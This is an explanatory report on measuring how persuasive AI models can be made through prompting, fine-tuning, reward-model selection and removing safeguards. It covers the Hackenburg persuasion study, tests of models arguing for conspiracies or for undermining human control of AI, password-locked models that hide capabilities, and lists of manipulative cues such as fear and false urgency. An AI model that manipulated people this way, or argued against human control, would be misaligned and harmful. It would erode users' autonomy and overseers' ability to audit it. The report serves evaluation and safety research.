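# Measuring how persuasive an AI system can be made through prompting and fine-tuning

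## What it means to measure the most persuasive an AI can be

Research on AI persuasion measures how much people's views change after they talk with an AI system or read text it has written. These systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. In a typical experiment, volunteers state their views before and after a model argues with them for a position. The results matter to anyone worried about propaganda at scale, or about AI systems that might one day persuade people in pursuit of their own goals.

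Most of these experiments test a model as released or with a one-line instruction to be persuasive. That is a reasonable way to measure what an ordinary user will encounter. Somebody running an influence campaign would go further. They could try many instructions and keep the best, train the model on conversations that have already changed minds, have it draft a dozen replies and send only the most promising, or give it information about each voter. An evaluator who wants to know how much these methods would add to the model's persuasiveness has to do some of the same work, and report how much they did and what they compared the results with.

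### Terms

The basic measure is the **persuasive effect**, which is the difference in average agreement, in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale, between people the AI tried to persuade and a **control group** randomly assigned to an experience with no persuasion. People's answers shift a little when they answer the same question twice, so a before-and-after comparison alone would mix that shift with the AI's effect. The control group is used to measure the shift.

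**Default behaviour** is what a model does as shipped, with no instruction to persuade. A **plain persuasion prompt** is an instruction such as "be as persuasive as you can", with no strategy given (a prompt is the text that tells a model what to do). **Elicitation** is deliberate effort to bring out the most a model can do, by prompting, training, selection of outputs or added information. The **elicited ceiling** is the largest persuasive effect that an evaluator has confirmed within a stated budget of effort, and the **elicitation gap** is the distance from a named baseline up to that ceiling. If $E(c)$ is the persuasive effect of a model set up in configuration $c$, $S$ is the set of configurations the evaluator tried and $b$ is the baseline, then

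$$\text{elicitation gap} = \max_{c \in S} E(c) - E(b).$$

The baseline $b$ can be default behaviour or a plain persuasion prompt, and the same ceiling gives a different gap for each.

Three methods besides prompting are common. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to imitate chosen examples, here persuasive messages or conversations. A reward model is a second model that scores outputs, here by how much each candidate reply is likely to change beliefs, so that the system can send the top-scoring one. Personalisation gives the model, or the reward model, facts about the person being persuaded.

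### Capability and propensity

Elicitation aims to measure capability, which is what a model can achieve when someone makes it try. Propensity is how often it tries. A test of default behaviour mixes the two. If a shipped model barely changes people's opinions of a carbon tax, it may be poor at persuasion, or it may be good at it but present both sides because its developer trained it to. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make this point about tests in general. They argue that a score supports only an inference about capability, based on assumptions about what being capable means, though people present scores as direct measurements. In persuasion tests, the assumption that most often fails is that the model was trying to persuade.

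Whether propensity matters as well as capability depends on the threat. A human propagandist supplies the intention, so capability is what matters, and a model's default restraint offers little protection if an instruction or further training removes it. For an AI system pursuing its own ends, propensity matters too, because the harm depends both on whether the system tries to manipulate people and on how well it would do so, and a ceiling measures only the second.

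Evaluators first worked out this reasoning for other dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and acting autonomously. By 2023 the large developers were relying on capability tests to decide what to train and release, which made a falsely low score a safety problem. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines that aimed for a score reflecting what a model could do after plausible further enhancement, partly because people who might misuse the model may prompt, fine-tune or otherwise modify it. A companion report from METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin for improvements that might be made by the developer before the next round of tests or by outsiders, particularly anyone who had stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). METR was already using the phrase "elicitation gaps" in its evaluation guide. In 2024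 Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave the name "evals gap" to a related observation. As *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, summarises it, models that fail a task when tested on their own often succeed with better tools and set-up.

Evaluators turned to fine-tuning for the same reason. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that major labs planned to use it in their evaluations, and describes a way to check whether it works by training a model to perform well only when it sees a password, then testing whether fine-tuning without the password recovers the hidden skill. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defined the target as the score a model can reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Almost the same definition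 can be used for persuasion.

### A large study of the levers

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the fullest data on what elicitation adds to persuasion. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, ran three experiments on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, registering each design publicly in advance. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, according to the paper's methods section, because many people took part in more than one experiment. Press coverage generally gives the number of responses as the number of participants.

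Each participant gave some demographic details, passed a short writing test and was randomly assigned one of 707 political issues. Each issue was presented as a stance, such as that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated on 0 to 100 scales whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. They also wrote down their reasons. They then had a text conversation of 2 to 10 turns with one of 19 models, which argued for the stance. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterwards, they answered the three questions again.

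The control group also talked with an AI, but about a subject like dogs, office work or digital books. In the first experiment, a fifth of the control group read a non-political text instead. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average answers afterwards, adjusting for each person's first answers to make the estimate more precise. Between about 2% and 4% of people dropped out after learning which condition they were in, and the rate differed slightly between conditions. The researchers therefore reran the analysis, pessimistically assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

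The researchers also randomised the configuration, which makes the design useful for studying elicitation. They randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, which of eight instructions it received (seven built around a strategy or a mixture of strategies, and one plain persuasion prompt) and whether it had personal information about the participant. In the second and third experiments, they also randomised whether the model was given extra training or paired with a reward model. The configuration therefore caused the differences between these conditions. The participants came from an online panel and do not represent the UK population, although weighting them to match the census by age, sex and education changed the results little. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if the absolute effects don't carry over to other groups, the relative effects of the configuration choices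 probably do.

### What the headline gains are measured against

The abstract reports that post-training and prompting methods "boosted persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively". Post-training is any training after a model has learned to predict text. In both comparisons, the baseline model had already been instructed to persuade, so the figures don't measure the difference between an ordinary chatbot and an optimised one.

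The 27% figure compares the most successful of the eight instructions with a plain persuasion prompt. With the plain prompt, the models moved people by 8.34 points on average. With the most successful instruction, which told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.60 points, or 1.27 times as large. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute's summary for general readers, correctly gives the plain prompt as the baseline.

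The article doesn't specify the comparison behind the 51% figure, but one in the supplement fits. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had a persuasive effect of 5.93 points without any training aimed at persuasion and 8.97 points when a reward model chose its replies, a ratio of 1.51. In the preprint of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the same change as an increase from about 6 points to 9. Both versions of the model were given one of the eight persuasion instructions at random, so this baseline is an average over eight prompts, some of which worked worse than the plain persuasion prompt, and is not quite a plain-prompt baseline either.

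| Headline figure | Baseline | Effect at baseline (points) | Effect with the method (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, prompting | Plain persuasion prompt, averaged across the experiments | 8.34 | 10.60 | 2.26 |
| 51%, post-training | Llama-3.1-8B with a mix of persuasion prompts | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |

The larger number should be quoted with caution because it comes from a single small model with a low starting point. The same 3.04 points added to the strongest unmodified model in the study, which began at 11.76, would be a gain of 26%. The larger number is also imprecise, since each of the two effects used to calculate it has a 95% confidence interval of nearly a point either way. And although the study counts the reward model as post-training, in this comparison it picked among replies that the small model wrote and did not change the small model itself.

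The paper's terms make the baseline easier to miss. Hackenburg and colleagues call a model with no persuasion training "Base", and describe the commercial models in that condition as "out-of-the-box". Both terms refer to the training, and the models were still instructed to persuade, as a note under one of the figures confirms. *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, Beckwith's press summary for the association that publishes *Science*, repeats both percentages without saying what they are relative to.

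The study did not measure how much more persuasive the best instruction makes a model than it is by default, because no participant discussed their political issue with a model that had no instruction to persuade. The control conversations were about dogs, so they show only what happens when the issue never comes up. Suppose a shipped model, asked about the issue, would move people $d$ points towards the stance. The best instruction's gap from default behaviour is then $10.60 - d$. If $d$ were 2 (an invented figure), the gap would be 8.6 points, nearly four times the 2.26-point difference behind the 27%. If $d$ were zero, the gap would be the full 10.60 points. This is conceivable because the list of stances balances left and right, so a steady political lean would tend to cancel out. Measuring $d$ would require one more arm in the experiment, with the same issues and models but no instruction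 to persuade.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing against a plain persuasion prompt isolates what skill and effort add once somebody has decided to persuade, which matters to a campaign choosing between a lazy and a careful use of the same model. Comparing against default behaviour shows how far misuse departs from what the public normally encounters. Human persuaders can also serve as a baseline. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled and highly incentivised people, which shows how AI ranks against them but not how much more persuasive it could be made.

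### Why a ceiling is a lower bound

Let $A$ be every configuration that some actor could build around a given model. The evaluator tries a subset $S$. The best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set, so

$$\max_{c \in S} E(c) \le \max_{c \in A} E(c),$$

and the elicited ceiling is a lower bound on the true maximum. Nothing in the inequality says how far below it lies. A ceiling of 12 points shows that the model can move these people by 12 points, on these issues, in this kind of conversation. It does not show that 15 is out of reach.

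Hackenburg and colleagues call their own result "likely a lower bound". Their reward model chose only among replies to the same instruction, which let them separate its effect from that of the prompt but gave it less variety to choose from. They write that a version free to choose across instructions could probably do better. Testers of other capabilities also treat their results as lower bounds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of the software used to help models complete tasks, notes that METR considers its widely cited estimates of how long a task AI can handle to be reasonable lower bounds, because proper elicitation can make a very large difference.

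The inequality concerns true effects, but an evaluator has only estimates. If they try forty configurations and report the highest estimate, it is probably too high, because it was likely selected partly through luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The estimate can even exceed the true maximum, in which case it is not a lower bound. The definition therefore requires a *confirmed* effect, one that holds up on data that weren't used to choose the configuration.

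Each persuasion test needs new participants, whereas a hacking test can often be scored automatically and repeated for little more than the cost of computing. The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B behind the 51% figure took about 1,650 participants each, and the estimates above are still imprecise. Evaluators of persuasion can therefore try far fewer configurations than evaluators of hacking, which is a reason to expect their measured ceilings to be further below the true maximum. However, some theories of communication hold that people are only so persuadable. If that is right, the audience may set the limit, and a modest search could already come close to it. Current data do not settle which of these effects dominates.

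In risk assessment, a high ceiling is good evidence of danger, but a low one is reassuring only if the developer searched at least as hard as any real adversary would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a low ceiling can be reassuring when the developer has the model tested by people who are at least as capable of misusing it as anyone who will later have access. That is feasible for a deployment with a known, limited set of users. It is close to hopeless for a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind the 51%, because the developer would have to outdo the entire machine-learning research community, including whatever methods that community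 invents later.

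## Deciding whose ceiling to measure and on which version of a model

How persuasive someone can make a model depends on what they can do to it and what they know about the people it talks to. Two actors who start from the same model can therefore reach very different ceilings, so an evaluator has to choose an actor before choosing methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign it to match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

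### Five actors and what they have

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. It also warns that a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could persuade the people who audit it. These actors have very different resources. The entries below for the platform, the developer and the misaligned system are inferences about what each would control.

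| Actor | Model access | Training data | Feedback on who was persuaded | Personal data | Contact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a chatbot subscription | The shipped model, including its refusals | Little or none | Whatever replies they see | What they can look up | Limited by their own time |
| Funded group with open-weight models and survey money | Full weights, which it can retrain | Tens of thousands of paid conversations | Survey answers before and after each conversation | Survey answers, purchased records | Minutes per person in tests, longer in a campaign |
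| Platform holding user histories | Its own model or a licensed one | Users' posts and messages | Clicks, replies and purchases, but seldom stated beliefs | Years of behaviour | Daily, for years |
| AI developer | Every version, including unreleased ones | Chat logs and paid conversations | User ratings, plus any surveys it runs | Chat histories | Repeated conversations |
| Misaligned AI system already talking to many users | Its own abilities, perhaps with no way to retrain itself | Its own conversations, if it can store them | Users' replies and later behaviour | What users tell it | Weeks or months with regular users |

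The funded group's costs are the easiest to estimate. To train their reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations for which they knew how much each person's view had changed. At the study's average of nine minutes each, that is about 8,400 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid ordinary crowd workers in their own study, the conversations alone would cost around £100,000. A national campaign could afford that, but most individuals could not. Choosing replies with the reward model made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. But the reward model was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so a group with only open-weight models would have to build a substitute, and it is unclear how well that would work.

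The actors can only partly be ranked by how persuasive they could make a system. A developer can do nearly everything a subscriber can, so the subscriber's maximum should not be higher than the developer's. A platform and a funded group are harder to compare. The platform knows far more about each person, but clicks are a poor measure of whether anyone changed their mind, and the group has paid for data on that. Evaluators will find contact time the hardest resource to reproduce. The median conversation in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' first study lasted 14 minutes, which makes it a fair test of a campaign's chatbot but a weak test of a system that people talk to every day.

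### Releases, refusals and access

A model's name is not enough to identify what an evaluator tested, because releases under the same name can differ in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believe differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The older release moved people by 8.62 points and the newer one by 11.76. In a head-to-head comparison, the gap was 3.50 points. That is more than they gained by replacing the plain prompt with the best one, and slightly more than the 3.19 points their fitted curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in training compute.

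Refusals are a second reason to specify the version. Developers train released models to decline some requests, and a conversation in which the model declines still counts towards the average. If the model complies in a share $p$ of conversations, then

$$E = p\,E_{\text{complies}} + (1-p)\,E_{\text{declines}}.$$

A safety update that lowers $p$ will usually lower $E$, even if the model argues just as well when it doesn't refuse. Dropping the refusals and averaging the remaining conversations doesn't fully solve this, because models probably refuse more often on some topics than on others, which would make the remaining conversations a non-random sample. It is better to test a version that doesn't refuse.

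Measuring the ceiling of a closed model usually requires the developer's help. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the guardrails on a deployed model can hide its ceiling. They recommend letting outside evaluators query "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without refusing, and switch off the filters around the model. They class this as black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning needs white-box access, the deepest level, so an evaluator who can only query a helpful-only model can search for better prompts but cannot measure what fine-tuning would add. Evaluators often have little time as well. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is very little for a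 persuasion experiment that has to recruit thousands of people.

The right version to test depends on the actor. Someone with a subscription faces the shipped model's refusals, so the shipped model is the right one to test. A group that can retrain open weights can remove the refusals, so the helpful-only version is a better guide to what that group could do. The helpful-only version is also the safer guide to a misaligned system's capability, because training a model to refuse users' requests may do little to restrain it when no user has asked for anything.

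### How often models agree to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which tests how often models go along with a request to persuade. A model is instructed to convince a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who rates the statement's truth at 20 or less out of 100. After each message, a third model judges whether it was an attempt to persuade, and a fourth flags outright refusals. The 600 statements are split evenly across six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone agrees are harmful. Three researchers also labelled a sample of messages, and the third model's judgements matched their majority verdict 84% of the time.

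Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and most did so on controversial issues, conspiracy theories and undermining control. In a small partial replication, Begmuratov (2026) found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. The models differed most on the clearly harmful topics. In one comparison, GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 such statements, though it refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. Its rate of attempts also varied by subject, from 48% for mass murder to 91% for torture.

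In February 2026 the group published an update on newer models, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). The table combines figures from both rounds.

| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56–74%, depending on which models play the user and the judge |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 93–100%, depending on the subject |
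| Claude 4 Opus | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | under 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | about 25% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also declined 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and undermining control, up from close to zero. Google's models varied the most. After the researchers reported their first results to Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions, according to their summary for general readers, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro then reversed the improvement. Its compliance rate fell to 75% when the researchers cut two sentences from the instruction, and by much more when they raised the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons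 before it answers. The reasoning setting made no such difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures don't measure effects on people, because no people take part. The judging model decides only whether a message tries to persuade, and it is very bad at telling how hard the message tries. When Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue at varying strengths, the judge identified the right setting 86% of the time when choosing between two settings and 2% of the time when choosing among a hundred. The researchers chose to count attempts partly because nobody could ethically try to talk real volunteers into these acts. The result helps in judging safeguards and estimating $p$ in the equation above on similar requests, but it contains no information about $E_{\text{complies}}$.

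There is some evidence from human participants that a model can attempt manipulation more often without persuading more people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy topics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of these techniques when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both conditions changed more minds than one-sided information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On a financial decision, however, the instruction to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing views. The frequency of attempts is therefore at best an unreliable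 guide to their effect.

### GPT-4o with and without its safeguards

In an appendix, Kowal and colleagues warn that removing a model's refusals can also alter its style and the quality of its answers, and might leave it willing to argue for anything but much worse at arguing. They adapted their procedure to avoid this. An evaluator should check for it by comparing the original and modified models on a task that neither refuses.

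Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came close to running that check. They asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with a model that argued for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants then rated the theory again, and those who had heard the case for it had a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

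The first study used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards and the second used the standard version.

| | Safeguards removed | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 |
| Attempted to promote the theory when told to | 97% | 97% |
| Change in belief after arguing for the theory (points) | +13.6 (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) | +11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) |
| Change in belief after arguing against it (points) | −12.1 | −12.9 |

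The standard model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, so there were almost no refusals to remove, and the difference in persuasive effect was small. Costello and colleagues estimated it at 1.7 points (95% interval −0.4 to 3.9). This is good evidence that removing the safeguards did not make this particular version less persuasive, but weaker evidence that it made no difference, since the interval includes a gain of nearly four points.

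Two features of the design limit the comparison. Costello and colleagues recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to a version of the model. They also had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. That choice is reasonable, but it means the figures are before-and-after changes rather than persuasive effects, so the 13.6 points should not be ranked alongside Hackenburg's 11.76.

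Refusals mattered much more in the later studies. In the third, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the average rise in belief dropped to 4.55 points. The model now made the case for the theory in only 85.2% of conversations, and in the others belief fell by 14.4 points, often because the model had started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite side. Putting those numbers into the equation gives

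$$4.55 = 0.852\,E_{\text{complies}} - 0.148 \times 14.4,$$

so $E_{\text{complies}}$ is about 7.8 points. Roughly 4 points of the drop from 11.9 therefore came from weaker arguments and 3 from the model not making them. The split is approximate, because the conversations in which the model balked were not a random selection.

The fourth study randomly assigned people to one of four newer models, each told to promote the theory. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Belief fell by 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, which tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in most of the rest. Ranking far below the other models doesn't show that GPT-5.2 can't persuade, because it shifted belief by 14 points in the other direction. It is unknown how far it could raise belief in a conspiracy theory without its safeguards.

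### When the actor or version is missing

A persuasion result can be confusing if it is labelled only with the model's name. The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that voice conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues included ChatGPT-4o among the six models in their experiments on attitudes, and in the first experiment AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Someone who knew only the model's name could cite either result to answer whether GPT-4o is more persuasive than people, but the tests differed in medium, instructions and human opponents, and may have used different releases. The version can also change during a study. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data, so their Gemini figure mixes two models.

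The more serious mistake is to apply one actor's ceiling to another. Suppose a company tests its shipped model, finds a small effect because the model often declines, and later releases the weights. The figure was accurate for subscribers, but it is very little help in estimating what a funded group could achieve by retraining the model. Conversely, if an evaluator reports the effect of a helpful-only version without saying so, readers will assume that anyone with a subscription can produce it.

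## Prompting a model to persuade and choosing the form of the exchange

Writing a better instruction is the easiest way to make a model more persuasive. It needs no training data or access to the model's weights, so anyone with a chatbot subscription can do it, and better-equipped actors will. Most of the expense comes from testing each instruction on people. The evaluator also has to decide whether those people will read a single message or have a conversation with the model, and how long its replies will be. Some of these choices affect persuasiveness more than the prompt does.

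### Eight prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues took most of their strategies from research on how people persuade each other.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model, in outline |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
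| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the person's own moral values |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques found in debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Use any, all or none of the strategies above |
| None | Be as persuasive as possible (the plain persuasion prompt) |

The 27% figure comes from the information prompt, which beat the plain prompt by 2.26 points. Its average advantage across the experiments, with more weight given to more precise estimates, was 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt gained 1.37 points (0.92 to 1.81). Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain prompt. Deep canvassing has a good record when human campaigners use it on doorsteps, so an evaluator could reasonably have chosen it and would then have reported a lower figure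 than one who used the plain prompt.

The mega prompt also did worse than the information prompt, although it allowed the models to argue from information. Asking a model to choose the best method is evidently not a reliable way to find it.

Eight strategies cover only a few of the possible prompts, and models can respond differently to slight changes in wording. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) sampled prompts much more widely in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Their models tried to get people to sign real petitions, and in one condition each conversation used a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. About 2,100 people were in that condition, or roughly eleven per prompt, which is enough to estimate how well a typical prompt does but far too few to identify the best one. The information prompt increased support for the petitions by 0.20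 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. The best prompt also depends on what the evaluator measures, since in a second experiment the information prompt was the weakest of eight at getting people to sign.

### Why the information prompt might work

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the information prompt's advantage to **information density**, the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes per conversation. They had GPT-4o extract the claims from every message and compared its counts with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages (the correlation was 0.87). Across the eight prompts, each additional claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, seven to eight more claims would account for the information prompt's whole advantage. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o, the most persuasive unmodified model in the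 study, made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. A growing share of the claims were also false, but the number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not they were accurate.

The researchers then estimated how much the number of claims could explain of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, including variation due to the model, its training and its use of personal data. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, used those predictions to explain people's final attitudes, and compared the result with the most they could explain using everything they knew about the conditions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers. These figures describe differences between conditions, so they don't show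 how much claims explain why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

Randomly assigning the prompts makes this evidence much stronger than an ordinary correlation. If the researchers had only compared conversations that had many claims with those that had few, open-minded participants could have skewed the result, because they might ask more questions, draw more facts out of the model, and be easier to persuade anyway. Random assignment makes these participants equally likely to get any of the prompts, so they can't produce a difference between the prompts' averages.

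That establishes that the prompts caused the differences in both claims and persuasion. It doesn't establish that the claims caused the persuasion, because a prompt changes other things too. Let $T_j$ be the effect of prompt $j$ relative to the plain prompt, $\Delta C_j$ the number of claims it adds, $\beta$ the true effect of one more claim, and $O_j$ the effect of everything else it changes, such as the model's tone or its air of authority. Then

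$$T_j = \beta\,\Delta C_j + O_j.$$

The experiments measure $T_j$ and $\Delta C_j$. The slope of $T_j$ against $\Delta C_j$ equals $\beta$ only if $O_j$ is unrelated to $\Delta C_j$ across the prompts. If the information prompt also makes a model sound more like an expert, the slope of 0.30 includes some of the effect of sounding like an expert as well as the effect of the claims. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion is also imprecise because there are only eight prompts. It is 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

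*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model argued against it. The researchers then varied the procedure one feature at a time. The effect fell substantially only when the model had to persuade people without using evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it could still say that the theory was false. Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them did not substantially reduce the effect. For debunking, then, an instruction to persuade may add very little to an instruction to set out the relevant counterevidence.

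This is good evidence that factual argument matters when a model is correcting a conspiracy theory, but an imprecise test of information density. The restricted model lost its reasoning along with its facts, and a model forbidden to use evidence may argue badly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) raise that objection to an earlier experiment of the same kind in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Removing all the facts also provides little evidence about whether 25 claims work better than 10.

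The main evidence that the information prompt's advantage varies comes from Chen and colleagues. They gave the same prompt to seven models from 2025, in two experiments with 19,145 participants, and found no overall gain over a plain prompt. In the first experiment, the information prompt increased the share of people taking the AI's side on the minimum wage by 13.9 percentage points, and the plain prompt by 13.3. On university fees for illegal immigrants, the figures were 19.6 and 21.0. The information prompt made some models more persuasive and others less. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques, and found almost no relationship between the use of explicit sources and numbers and how much people changed their minds. This finding is only correlational, because the techniques were not randomly assigned, but the comparison between the two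 prompts was randomised.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues tested newer models and used two familiar American issues, on which participants may already have heard most of the facts, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used hundreds of British issues. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't simply add the British study's 2.26 points to another model's plain-prompt score. The information prompt is a strong candidate to include in a search, but it needs to be tested again on the model being evaluated.

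### Instructing a model to manipulate

Somebody who wants to persuade at any cost might try fear or guilt before facts. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal with or without an explicit instruction to manipulate, suggests that this adds less than one might expect. It consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries and three subjects (public policy, finance and health). Conversations ran for at least five turns, and the researchers tracked eight manipulative cues:

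- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The comparison group read one-sided cards, so the results measure what a conversation adds to such material rather than persuasive effects in the sense used here. The researchers recorded whether people who started out opposed to the model's goal crossed the midpoint of a 0 to 100 scale, and whether the belief became stronger in those who were neutral or already agreed. The researchers also used two measures of whether people would act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

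On public policy, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of replies containing a cue, but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. There were some significant differences in the other two subjects.

In the finance experiments, people divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one of them. The explicit instruction helped the model strengthen existing preferences, but did not help it get more people to switch preferences or stake their own bonus on the investment.

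In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to have side effects. Here the explicit instruction did get more people to switch than either the hidden goal alone or the cards. But the model with only a hidden goal performed poorly on health, and was even less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The explicit instruction may therefore have helped by making a cautious model argue harder, rather than through the manipulative cues themselves.

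The explicit instruction had a clear advantage on two of the twelve outcomes. The researchers counted the cues only in the public policy conversations, the subject on which they had checked their automated judge against human ratings. We therefore don't know how much the instruction changed the model's behaviour in finance and health, where it seems to have had some effect on people.

The difference wasn't significant, but the study could easily have missed a gain of a point or two from manipulation. Each condition had about 1,100 people on average in each subject area, further divided by their starting views, and converting a 0 to 100 scale into a yes-or-no outcome discards information. On the other hand, the researchers also told the model that had only a hidden goal not to deceive people or make things up, which should have widened the gap, if anything.

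Some cues may help while others backfire. People tended to change their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. But the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. To find out whether a particular cue works, an evaluator would have to assign it at random.

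### A single message or a conversation

Early research on AI persuasion often had people read a single text written by a model. This is cheaper than a live conversation, and it is a fair test of an actor who can only send leaflets. It probably underestimates how persuasive an actor who can hold a conversation would be.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared participants who read a 200-word persuasive message with participants who talked with the model that had written it.

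| Model | Effect of the message (points) | Advantage of conversation (points) | Advantage as reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 | 41 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 | 52 |

The figures in the first row are slightly inconsistent, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. The points most likely come from comparing the two formats directly, and the percentages from comparing each format with the control group. Either way, changing the format had a larger effect than changing from the plain prompt to the best one.

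Why conversation works is less clear. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so people who talked with a model spent longer on the issue and probably read far more text, and they could also answer back. Someone deciding whether to build a chatbot or send a leaflet doesn't need to separate these differences, because they would get all of them together. But an evaluator can't tell from this comparison whether a much longer message would close the gap.

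Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a single message from GPT-5.2 reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as a dialogue with it did. This was their second experiment, which had 903 participants. In their first, cutting the length of the model's replies by about half did not substantially change the effect.

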